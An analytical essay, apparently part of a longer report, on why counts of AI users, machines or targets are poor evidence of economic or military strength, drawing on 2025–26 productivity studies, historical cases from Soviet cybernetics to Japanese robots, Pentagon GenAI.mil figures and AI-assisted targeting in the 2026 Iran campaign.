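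In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, who said that AI had raised labour productivity in their firms by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also calculated productivity gains from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment. These gains were smaller, at about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

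Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects improvements that haven't yet brought in revenue. It could equally mean that executives overrate the technology. Even the lower figures depend on executives' judgement about which changes AI caused, so they aren't an independent check.

The executives' gains were associated mainly with new or better products and with reaching customers more effectively, rather than with cutting costs. This is a problem for the formula, which counts only cost savings, and for anyone who adds up firms' gains to get a national one. If a furniture shop uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from another shop, its revenue per worker rises, but the country may not produce any more furniture.

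An average also combines very different firms. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, divides them into three groups in an interview with 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. Some firms have become less productive because they employ many people to work out how to use AI but have no results yet. Most haven't started using it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made significant gains.

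Similarly, Goldman Sachs found in March that there was no link between AI and productivity across the economy as a whole, but that there were gains of around 30% in two particular uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Building data centres can raise a country's output whether or not anyone does useful work in them. The empty Chinese data centres of 2025 added to China's output while contractors were building them. Growth during an AI boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

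*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare a simulation that includes the data centre boom with one that does not. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). In this comparison, that spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because companies imported most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

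None of that 0.6% comes from using AI, because Furman left productivity out of the simulation. He describes the signs of a productivity gain so far as "debatable and not large". His calculation depends on one model and assumes that 75% of the equipment comes from abroad, but he notes that trade data suggest a higher share, which would make the effect smaller.

American labour productivity has grown well, by an average of 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, according to Furman's interview with 冯. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total, which would be about a thirtieth of the increase of more than 14% over that period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly concludes that AI's effect on national productivity seems small so far and that growth picked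 up mostly before generative AI spread.

The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2024, while British productivity fell by 0.7%. AI is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly three percentage points in a single year, because Filippucci and colleagues expect similar gains from AI in the two countries.

Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment, so economists calculate total factor productivity, the part of growth left after accounting for additional labour and capital. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that the American gains in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, and that it was falling on the 2026 data.

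Some evidence is more favourable. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared American industries and found that AI was associated with higher productivity in their main model. The association weakens when they set the model up differently, so the evidence is only tentative.

### Why the gains may take years

Weak results could mean that firms are still paying for gains they haven't yet received. The usual version of this argument is the *productivity J-curve*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out in 2021. After firms adopt a major technology, measured productivity falls, then recovers and rises above its old level. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, applies the J-curve to AI.

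The fall comes partly from how statisticians count output. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, who complete 1,000 audits a year. It assigns eight of them to redesign the work around AI, and the others complete 920 audits. Measured productivity falls by 8%. The redesign is an investment, much like a new building, but the statistics don't count it as output because the firm made it for its own use. Two years later, all 100 employees are doing audits again and complete 1,150. Measured productivity is now 25% above its lowest point and 15% above where it began. The 25% overstates the later improvement because the redesign wasn't counted as output at the lowest point.

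Factories went through something similar with electricity. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, a steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Many manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the big rise in factory productivity came only in the 1920s.

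AI could pay off much sooner. A firm can change its software without waiting for its building to wear out, and AI can do some of the reprogramming. But the firm may have to get scattered records into a form that a model can use, and Appel and colleagues suggest that the cost could hold some firms back. Rapid progress may also prolong the dip if a company that has just reorganised around one generation of AI has to reorganise again for the next.

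Census data on American factories from 2017 and 2021 provide direct evidence of a J-curve for an earlier kind of AI. Using these data, McElheran and colleagues found that industrial AI lowered productivity at first, especially in older businesses, but that factories that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster later on. The finding about later growth covers only factories that survived, not any that reorganised, never recovered and closed.

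### Telling delay from absence

The J-curve can explain away any disappointing figure unless its supporters say when the gains should arrive and what should happen first. National productivity is a poor test for now. With Acemoglu's inputs, if people already did a fifth of the affected tasks with AI, the total gain would be 20% × 20% × 14%, or about 0.6%. That is around 0.15 percentage points a year over the four years since ChatGPT's release, or 0.3 if the assumed saving is doubled. Ordinary swings in productivity growth can hide either amount, so the lack of a clear national effect could mean that AI doesn't work very well, or that it works well but few firms use it deeply.

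Other observations would separate the two explanations better.

| What to observe | If the gains are delayed | If the gains are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganised early, including those that later closed | They fall behind similar firms, then overtake them | They never gain a lasting lead |
| Spending on training, data and redesign | It is large, and output rises as it tapers off | It is small, or no rise in output follows |
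| Industries where AI can help most | Productivity picks up there first | They do no better than before, relative to other industries |
| Trials that cover whole jobs | Savings survive checking and rework | Savings disappear outside isolated tasks |

The evidence on spending doesn't fit a deep J-curve at the typical firm. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. Staff time would add to that, but a firm spending so little has probably not begun a costly reorganisation. Shallow use more easily explains its weak results, and waiting won't improve them unless the firm changes how it works.

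In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who said their organisations were scaling up AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit didn't change. This is weak evidence against the view that gains follow as use deepens. One year may be too short for gains to appear, but delay will be a much less convincing explanation if the pattern continues for several more years.

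The industry evidence is slightly more encouraging. The OECD found that total factor productivity grew fastest in 2024 in information and communication services and professional services, where AI can help most. This is evidence that AI raised productivity only if these industries' lead over others was also larger than it was before 2023.

Brynjolfsson thinks the later, rising part of the curve has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his argument that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". One good year is weak support, particularly since Mihov says growth slowed again in 2026. Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*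 (2025). Furman's figure of 2.1% since 2019 puts Brynjolfsson ahead, but he could win even if AI contributes very little, because much of that growth came before firms used generative AI.

A better forecast would predict how firms that reorganised around AI will differ from similar firms that didn't. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes watching a range of indicators to see whether AI's effects move beyond investment into productivity and jobs. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and a comparison with China would need to follow firms in both countries for several years. Until then, even accurate productivity figures could give the wrong ranking of the two countries. If Chinese factories were partway through an expensive reorganisation that American firms had not yet attempted, China would look less productive while it was preparing to pull ahead.

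## Economic comparisons misled by counts of machines

Officials and economists compared countries by counting machines long before generative AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their conclusions. They often knew roughly how many computers, robots or automated factories a country had or planned to build, but much less about how well the machines worked and what people did with them.

### Soviet plans for a computer-run economy

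In the early 1960s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use computers to run its economy. Soviet leaders had taken up cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, the government was directing the construction of computer factories by 1961, and the Communist Party wanted a national network to collect economic data in real time. The plan was so ambitious that the CIA set up a panel to investigate it.

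Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned in a 1962 memo that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology", with self-teaching computers managing whole groups of industries.

*Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, an encyclopedia article, argues that American intelligence mistook enthusiasm in Soviet institutes for government policy. It cites a CIA report that about 1,000 specialists, including physicists, biologists and linguists, attended a conference on the philosophy of cybernetics in July 1962. It also cites the historian Slava Gerovitch, who found that many career-minded scientists were using "cybernetics" as a buzzword. Scientists who merely renamed their projects would have raised a count of Soviet cyberneticists without bringing computer-run factories any closer.

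Some government analysts were more cautious than Schlesinger. A declassified CIA report on Soviet AI research described the whole field as "far out" and its potential as impossible to evaluate yet. But it predicted that AI would greatly strengthen a centralised system like the Soviet one if it could improve economic planning. A later CIA report, using information up to June 1966, described Soviet cybernetics as evolving gradually under a council of the Academy of Sciences. Soviet cybernetics was still largely a research programme four years after Schlesinger's memo.

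The network never came close to running the economy. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov wanted to link thousands of computing centres, but the Soviet leadership would not pay for the full scheme, and ministries built separate systems that mostly couldn't exchange data. The Wilson Quarterly attributes the failure to a slow and reluctant bureaucracy. Schlesinger had evidence of inputs and intentions, but no one anywhere had shown that a computer could manage a complex of industries. Even a working system would have had to spread through an economy that, on Ding's evidence, was unusually slow to adopt its own inventions.

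Schlesinger wrote only that this "may" happen, and governments have good reason to consider unlikely threats. But it would be a mistake to treat such a warning as an estimate of who was ahead.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Twenty years later, a Japanese plan caused similar alarm. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and the planners hoped people could talk to them in ordinary language.

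The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States, and they called for a national response. Western governments soon funded large programmes of their own, partly because of the Japanese project. These included the Strategic Computing Initiative in the United States and the Alvey Programme in Britain.

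By 1992, the Japanese researchers had built working parallel computers and the software to run logic programs on them, but not the machines promised in the early plans, which were meant to reason and converse. Few companies wanted the specialised hardware because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Japan's project trained many researchers, so the money wasn't all wasted. But people who saw it as a threat inferred Japan's future capability from the project's budget and goals. They also assumed that its method, logic programming on special machines, was the right one. If it had been, a ten-year head start might have mattered a lot.

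### Half of the world's robots

Japan's industrial robots were already working in its factories, so they were better evidence of economic strength than the Fifth Generation plans. Yonemoto (1984), in *History and future outlook for robots in Japan*, estimated that Japan had about half of the world's industrial robots. He worked for the Japan Industrial Robot Association, which had an interest in a high estimate, but few people doubted that Japan was ahead. Miller, in *Robotics Manufacturing the Rise of Japan*, writes that Japan was seen as a leader in two early contests, one to install the most robots and the other to build the best ones.

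The size of Japan's lead depended partly on how each country defined "robot". Japan counted manual manipulators, which are mechanical arms that a person steers, and fixed-sequence machines, which repeat the same movements in the same order. The United States counted neither, and the U.S. International Trade Commission excluded both from its 1983 study of the American robot industry.

A difference in definitions can make one country appear to lead when the two are equal. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 programmable robots and 20,000 fixed-sequence machines. If one counts both types as robots and the other counts only the programmable ones, the first reports 30,000 robots and the second reports 10,000. The first then appears to have 75% of their combined total.

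The wider definition would have exaggerated Japan's lead, but Japan probably led under a narrower one too. Cohen and Zysman write in their 1988 paper *Manufacturing Innovation and American Industrial Competitiveness* that robots and programmable machine tools both appeared early in the United States, but that Japanese companies used them much more extensively.

American officials worried about depending on Japan for robots, as well as about having too few. Americans had invented the industrial robot, but by the 1980s most of the robots the United States imported came from Japan. Miller writes that concern about this dependence led the government to commission the 1983 study. Dependence on a rival's machines is a reasonable concern, but it is a different problem from having too few machines.

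Robot counts were a poor guide to the strength of Japan's economy as a whole. The economy stagnated in the 1990s after property and share prices collapsed, despite the country's large stock of robots. The Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* estimates that robots generated ¥4.1 trillion of value added in manufacturing in 1997, equal to 0.8% of GDP. By that estimate, Japan would have lost about 0.4% of GDP if it had had half as many robots and used them equally well, which is too small a difference to determine which of two large economies is stronger.

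The 0.8% figure may understate how much robots helped Japan's economy, because a car factory that lost its robots might also lose export customers, and its suppliers might lose work. But robots were rare outside manufacturing, so even a perfect count would have left out the shops, offices and hospitals where much of the population worked. Analysts who counted robots missed both their effect on output and the share of the economy they could affect.

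### The same machines in American and Japanese factories

A count can also mislead when two countries have nearly the same equipment. In the 1980s, manufacturers in both the United States and Japan were installing flexible manufacturing systems. These are groups of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that can switch from one part to another without a long stop to reset the machines. They are most useful to companies that make many different products in small batches.

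Some observers took the rapid growth in the number of flexible manufacturing systems as evidence that a new kind of industry was about to arrive. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* surveyed 253 facilities, found exponential growth in the United States, Japan and Western Europe, and concluded that the "factory of the future" would soon be widespread.

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied how companies used the systems and published the results in the Harvard Business Review in 1986. His sample contained 35 systems in the United States and 60 in Japan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*. Cohen and Zysman quote the main figures. The last row of this table is approximate, calculated by multiplying the two rows above it.

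| Average for one flexible system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7 | 6 |
| Different parts made | 10 | 93 |
| Yearly output of each part | 1,727 | 258 |
| Yearly output of all parts | about 17,300 | about 24,000 |

The American systems had slightly more machines than the Japanese ones but made about a ninth as many different parts. They also seem to have made fewer parts in total, roughly 2,500 a year per machine compared with 4,000 in Japan. These figures are only a rough guide to how heavily the machines were used, because some parts take much longer to cut than others.

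Jaikumar also found that the Japanese systems took on new products 22 times as fast. One Seiko plant with 150 robots could make 3,000 different watches and switch models in about 15 seconds. Seiko was introducing three new models a day. The plant's 40 workers were engineers, who worked on new products instead of tending the machines.

Jaikumar wrote that "it is the management that makes the difference." Many of the American companies had bought flexible equipment and then used it for mass production, and some got worse results than they had with the conventional machines it replaced.

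Variety isn't always the right goal, however. According to a book on manufacturing from the National Academies Press, a flexible system is worth more to a company whose parts change often than to one that mass-produces a standard part. An American tractor maker that needed only ten parts would gain nothing by making 93, but it would probably have paid for flexibility it had no use for.

A larger study, Tchijov's *FMS in Use* (1989), found no such gap in variety. Its databank covered 799 systems in 26 countries, including more than 150 each in Japan and the United States. In the five main user countries, the average number of products per system ranged only from 172 in France to 182 in West Germany. Japanese systems did make their products in somewhat smaller batches, averaging 104 units compared with 128 in the United States.

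A few extreme systems had a large effect on these averages. When Tchijov left out seven Western systems that each made more than 2,000 products, the Western average fell to 98. Almost two thirds of Western systems made 50 products or fewer. Typical American and Japanese systems could therefore have differed more than the national averages did.

The databank also shows differences in cost and results, though they don't all favour Japan.

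| Average for one flexible system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $11.7 million | $7.8 million |
| Staff needed, compared with before | about a fifth | a sixth |
| Machines needed, compared with before | about an eighth | between a third and a quarter |

American systems cost more even after allowing for their greater complexity. Tchijov suggests some innocent reasons, such as expensive inspection equipment and the large number of American systems in the aerospace industry. Japanese companies saved more labour and made the largest cuts in the time between order and delivery. American companies saved more on machines.

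Jaikumar's study is better evidence about management because he compared systems that made similar products, while Tchijov's is better evidence about national averages. Together they make it likely that many American companies used flexible systems badly, but they don't support the claim that Japanese industry as a whole was nine times as flexible. A count of systems would have shown the two countries nearly level and would have missed the difference in how well companies used them.

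Spending was no better a guide than machine counts. Cohen and Zysman report that General Motors invested $50 billion in production over several years and still had the lowest profit margins in its industry. In February 1990, *Making Things Better*, an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, warned that "U.S. manufacturing is in trouble" because foreign competitors made better products.

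### Computers in the United States and Europe

After 1995, American companies got more from information technology (IT) than European companies did. Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.4% over the same periods. Much of the American acceleration came from industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade. Economists were puzzled that Europe did not speed up too, because European companies could buy the same IT at similar prices.

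One possible explanation was that Americans had more computers, and IT capital per hour worked was indeed much higher in the United States. Another was that the United States was an easier place to use them, with a larger market and lighter regulation. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tested a third, that American companies were managed in a way that got more out of IT.

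To separate the companies from the country, they compared American-owned and other workplaces in Britain, all of which faced British laws and British customers. They had 21,746 yearly observations of factories, shops and other establishments from 1995 to 2003. Their method can be simplified to

log of output per worker = (b + d) × log of IT capital per worker + other factors

where d applies only to American-owned workplaces. The other factors include materials, buildings and other equipment, as well as lasting differences between individual workplaces. In industries that used IT heavily, b was 0.012 and d was 0.037. With 10% more IT capital, an American-owned workplace therefore produced about 0.5% more per worker, and other workplaces only about 0.1% more. (The paper describes this as 4.9% and 1.2% more for a doubling of IT. The equation actually gives about 3.5% and 0.9%, but the American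 effect is four times as large either way.)

The *amount* of IT explained very little of the American lead in productivity. Across all industries, American-owned workplaces were 3.2 percentage points more productive than those owned by other multinationals, after allowing for differences in their other inputs. American-owned workplaces also had more IT, so someone comparing stocks of computers would have identified the right leader, but the extra IT accounted for only about 0.2 of the 3.2 points.

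American companies might have bought British workplaces that were already good with computers. To test this, Bloom and colleagues looked at workplaces that changed owners. Before the takeovers, workplaces that American companies later bought got no more from IT than those that other companies later bought. A difference appeared two to three years after the takeover, which is consistent with the new owners needing time to reorganise the work. This is the most persuasive part of the design, but it has only 261 observations from before takeovers, and the statistical evidence that the effect of IT changed is fairly weak.

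The British data contain nothing about management, so the researchers combined a telephone survey of managers with data on IT and company accounts for 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers asked open questions about hiring, promotion, rewards, and what the firm did about poor performers. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers. American firms scored higher on average, and firms with higher scores got more from their computers. Once the researchers allowed for this link between management and the benefit from IT, the extra benefit American firms got fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

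Other aspects of management, such as shop-floor methods and targets, had no clear link with the benefits of IT. This may be because computers change people's jobs, so a firm gains more if it can move staff into new roles and reward those who find better ways to work. But nobody assigned management methods at random, and firms with high scores may have had other strengths that the survey did not measure.

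Bloom and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how much this mattered for whole economies. IT capital per hour was growing by about 22% a year. Multiplying that by the American advantage of 0.037 gives about 0.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in industries that used IT heavily. Those industries employed about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy would be

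0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percentage points a year

American productivity growth was at least 0.8 percentage points faster than Europe's from 1995 to 2004. Better use of IT could explain about half of the difference if companies in the United States gained as much from IT as American-owned workplaces in Britain did.

Jaikumar's American factories used programmable tools badly, but these American multinationals were using computers well ten years later. Differences between industries explain part of this contrast. Cohen and Zysman reported in 1988 that the United States led in office automation but trailed in factory automation. The practices that help a retailer use computers may also differ from those that help an engineering firm use programmable tools. Skill at using technology is therefore not a fixed national trait, and evidence about computers in the 1990s can't show which country will use AI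 better.

### Programmable tools in small Japanese firms

Some adoption figures from the 1980s did help predict economic strength. Cohen and Zysman report that programmable machines, including machine tools that follow coded instructions, were several times more widespread in Japan than in the United States. About 40% of the Japanese machines were in smaller firms.

Japanese manufacturing faced a severe test between 1985 and the end of 1987, when the dollar lost about half its value against the yen and Japanese goods became much more expensive for Americans. A comparable rise in the dollar in the early 1980s had stopped American industrial investment from growing and caused huge trade deficits. But Japanese companies increased their investment in production, and Japan kept its trade surplus. By late 1986, some major firms said they could manufacture competitively in Japan even if a dollar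 bought only 120 yen.

Programmable tools weren't the only reason Japanese companies could keep their prices down. A stronger yen made imported raw materials cheaper, and some companies had unusually high profits that they could give up. American limits on imports had helped create those profits by keeping prices high. Government emergency measures to increase imports also make the trade surplus harder to interpret. The adoption figures were useful but inconclusive evidence that Japanese manufacturers could adapt.

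These figures were more informative than a national total because they showed the share of machines in small firms. A large company can install an automated line to satisfy its directors or attract a subsidy, and absorb the loss if it fails. A workshop with 20 employees usually can't afford to let an expensive machine stand idle, so its purchase is better evidence of regular use. Small firms also made many of the parts in Japan's cars and electronics, and improvements in their work could benefit the exporters they supplied.

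It also helped that the figures covered one kind of machine and that there was separate evidence of how Japanese companies used it. The figures supported a claim about manufacturing over the next few years. Anyone who used them to predict that Japan's whole economy would overtake America's would have been as wrong as those who based that prediction on robot counts.

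## From fielded systems to military results

Armed forces can also buy advanced equipment and use it badly, and they may take much longer than manufacturers to find out. A manufacturer usually learns within a few years whether a new machine pays for itself, but an army may go decades without a major war. Once it fights one, its government has good reasons to keep many of the results secret. Public claims about military AI therefore depend heavily on the figures officials choose to announce.

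Those figures can describe any of five levels.

| Level | What it describes | In a supply unit | In an air campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use the system | Clerks have accounts | A headquarters has targeting software |
| Use | Who uses it, and how often | Clerks use it every morning | Officers plan strikes with it |
| Output | What they produce with it | Orders for spare parts | Targets processed |
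| Tactical effect | What changes in the fighting | More tanks can move | The enemy launches fewer missiles |
| War aim | What the country is fighting for | The enemy withdraws | The enemy accepts terms |

A gain at one level may not produce a gain at the next. If software lets clerks order parts twice as fast but the warehouse is empty, the number of working tanks will not increase.

### Force employment and the capacity to change

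Counts of weapons predict the winners of wars poorly in statistical tests. To explain this, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that results in land battles since the First World War have depended mainly on *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its people and equipment. By 1914, artillery and machine guns could destroy almost any troops who stood in the open. Armies learned to survive with methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, move between patches of cover in small groups, and advance while their own side's fire forces the defenders to take cover. Defenders hide, prepare positions far behind the front line and keep troops in reserve. These methods require long training and junior leaders who can make their own decisions, which some governments don't trust their officers to do.

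In Biddle's account, better weapons are mainly effective against armies that haven't mastered these methods. During the 1991 Gulf War, many Iraqi crews piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in properly, and American tanks with heat-sensing sights destroyed them from a distance with very few losses. Biddle thinks the same tanks would have suffered far heavier losses against a skilled defender. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had many more tanks than the Germans and the support of heavy bombers, but failed to break through a deep German defence. The theory suggests that AI which spots exposed vehicles will be most useful against an army that leaves its vehicles exposed. However, Biddle developed it for land battles, so it is less reliable for air campaigns.

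Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asks which armed forces manage to take up a major innovation. According to his adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), they need money and the capacity to change the organisation, including its training, careers and idea of its main job. Money matters less if civilian companies already make the technology. Horowitz expects such change to be harder for older organisations and for those that rarely experiment. He counts the reorganisation as part of "adoption", so his term covers depth of use as well as adoption in the narrow sense.

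Aircraft carriers show why buying the equipment isn't enough. According to a CSET essay, the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft before they fought each other, but the Americans worked out a better way to organise and operate them. The essay draws on Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment. He held that new technology transforms war only when armed forces also develop new ways of operating and often new kinds of unit. CSET found that neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI, but that finding predates the systems both countries use today.

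Horowitz's theory is most useful for the step from access to serious use, and Biddle's for the step from output to tactical effect. Neither theory explains why a country might win its battles but not get what it wants from the war.

### A million and a half users

The Pentagon's best-publicised AI figures measure access and use. On 9 December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives its staff versions of commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini and announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

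In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). In the official announcement on 23 June, however, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil, a count that includes anyone who tried it once.

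Earlier figures make it look very unlikely that 1.5 million people use GenAI.mil daily. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (22 May 2026) cited a Pentagon post reporting 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, the questions or instructions that people type. That is about 44 prompts per user over the roughly 120 weekdays since the launch, or an average of about 480,000 prompts per weekday. Even if nobody sent more than one prompt a day, only 37% of users could have used the platform on an average weekday. If people sent five prompts on each day they used it, the average would be about 96,000 people, or 7%.

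Use was growing, so the daily number in June was probably higher than this average. But if 1.5 million people each sent five prompts a day, they would send 7.5 million a day and pass the total for the platform's first five months in eight working days. A month after the May post, CDAO was still counting prompts in "tens of millions". Michael's statement fits the published totals only if hardly anyone sent more than one prompt a day, or if he was including other AI tools. He was more likely describing everyone who had ever used the platform.

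The share of staff counted as users also depends on which workforce figure is used. By the end of August the Pentagon counted 1.7 million users, which is 57% of the 3 million workforce that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives and 49% of Michael's 3.5 million. Some of those users were following orders. In December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in immediately and use AI every day, and a pop-up on their computers read "I want YOU to use AI".

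Most of the reported work is administrative. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he said would take five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not the people fighting in Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a person familiar with OpenAI's military customers, who described routine, document-heavy work in personnel, logistics and contracting.

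Office work can still affect a war, since a contract signed a month earlier may get a squadron its engines a month earlier. But the 200-hour example is one official's anecdote about output, and it doesn't show what the staff did with the other 195 hours. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency cites over 200 uses for AI and 55 models "in different stages of deployment". A count like that mixes trials with working systems. Comparing the share of aircraft fit to fly at bases that got the software early with the share at bases that got it late would give far better evidence of a military gain.

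### Thirteen thousand targets

The war with Iran provides evidence about the higher levels. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Park's CSIS analysis, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's later total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

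Some accounts already use that total to mean something else. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, Boot attributes 13,000 targets in the first month to American and Israeli forces together, but Park cites Pentagon officials for a joint total of over 15,000 by the fourteenth day. If the Pentagon's figure is right, Boot's is too low, and it may be the American count mistakenly attributed to both forces.

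Some of the confusion arises because armed forces count different things. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, explains in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that they may publish the number of targets, strikes or bombs. Several strikes can hit one target, and one strike can use several bombs. Israel announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs in the first days, while the United States mostly announced targets.

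| Count | Whose forces | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets | United States | First 24 hours | Park |
| Over 2,000 targets | United States | First four days | Airwars |
| Over 15,000 targets | United States and Israel | First 14 days | Park |
| 13,000 targets | United States and Israel | First month | Boot |
| Over 13,000 targets | United States | First 38 days | Klare |

The Americans struck far more targets on the first day than on an average day afterward. If the White House total is accurate, they struck about 12,000 over the next 37 days, or roughly 325 a day. Multiplying the first day's count by 38 would give nearly three times the White House total.

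### What AI did in the targeting

These reports centre on the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. Klare describes how it worked in the Iran campaign, drawing on a March speech by Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the American unit best placed to strike a given target and suggested the weapons and direction of attack. Officers had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this. Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, which helped users list and rank targets.

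Officials contradict one another about who chose the targets. Klare writes that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important ones. But Michael said that a specialist group still develops the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps to decide when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. Both accounts may be partly true if Maven can produce a list but a human group produced the main one. Both men also had something to promote or protect, since Stanley was praising Maven at a conference held by the company that sells it, and Michael was answering worries about machines choosing whom to kill.

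There is a reasonable case that AI brought an operational gain. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools sifted huge amounts of data in seconds and let commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. Speed matters most against targets that move. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes and the staff need 45 to find it, check it and assign an aircraft, the bomb hits empty ground. Cutting the 45 minutes to 20 makes a hit possible with the same aircraft and bomb.

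The pace of the campaign is consistent with such a gain. Airwars finds that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023, and that the Americans kept up a faster pace for over five weeks. The Israeli magazine *+972*, which Airwars cites, reported that at 100 to 200 targets a day the Israeli air force used to run out of valuable targets eventually, until an AI system called Habsora began producing them much faster. RUSI's analysts also think AI "seemingly enabled" the American pace in Iran.

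Tactical results followed too. Park's figures show that Iranian missile and drone launches dropped quickly after the first four days, and Israel reported that it had disabled 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day. Park cautions that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles, so the drop in launches doesn't measure how many it had lost.

### How much of the pace was due to AI

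The 1,000 targets struck on the first day are the most quoted evidence of AI's military effect, and probably the weakest. Park writes that American forces were working from Central Command's long-standing target list. Planners with years to prepare can strike many targets in a day without software that finds new ones quickly, though Maven may have helped match aircraft and weapons to the targets on the list.

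Aircraft and ammunition accounted for much of the later change in pace. The Americans slowed down after the first day, probably to save long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. They sped up between the seventh and tenth days, when Iran's air defences had become weak enough for aircraft to fly close and drop guided bombs costing under $100,000. After that they settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because crews needed rest, aircraft needed maintenance, and it took time to identify and check new targets and plan the attacks.

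The effect of faster targeting depends on which of these limits applied. In simplified form,

targets struck per day = the smaller of (targets prepared, targets that forces can reach)

Suppose that aircraft and missiles can strike 400 targets a day. AI doubles the number of strikes if the staff could prepare only 200 targets a day without it and can prepare 400 with it, but adds none if they could already prepare 400, even if it lengthens the target list. In Park's account, both strike capacity and target preparation limited the number of strikes after the tenth day, so AI could have made a large difference or hardly any. The later weeks are the best place to look for its effect, because the original target list was running out by then.

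Comparisons with earlier wars don't settle the matter, since the apparent gain depends on which war one picks.

| Earlier campaign | Figure given by Airwars | Why the comparison is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 150 targets at the start | Most bombs then were unguided |
| Iraq, 2003 | First day about half the "scale" of firepower used in Iran | Measures firepower, not targets |
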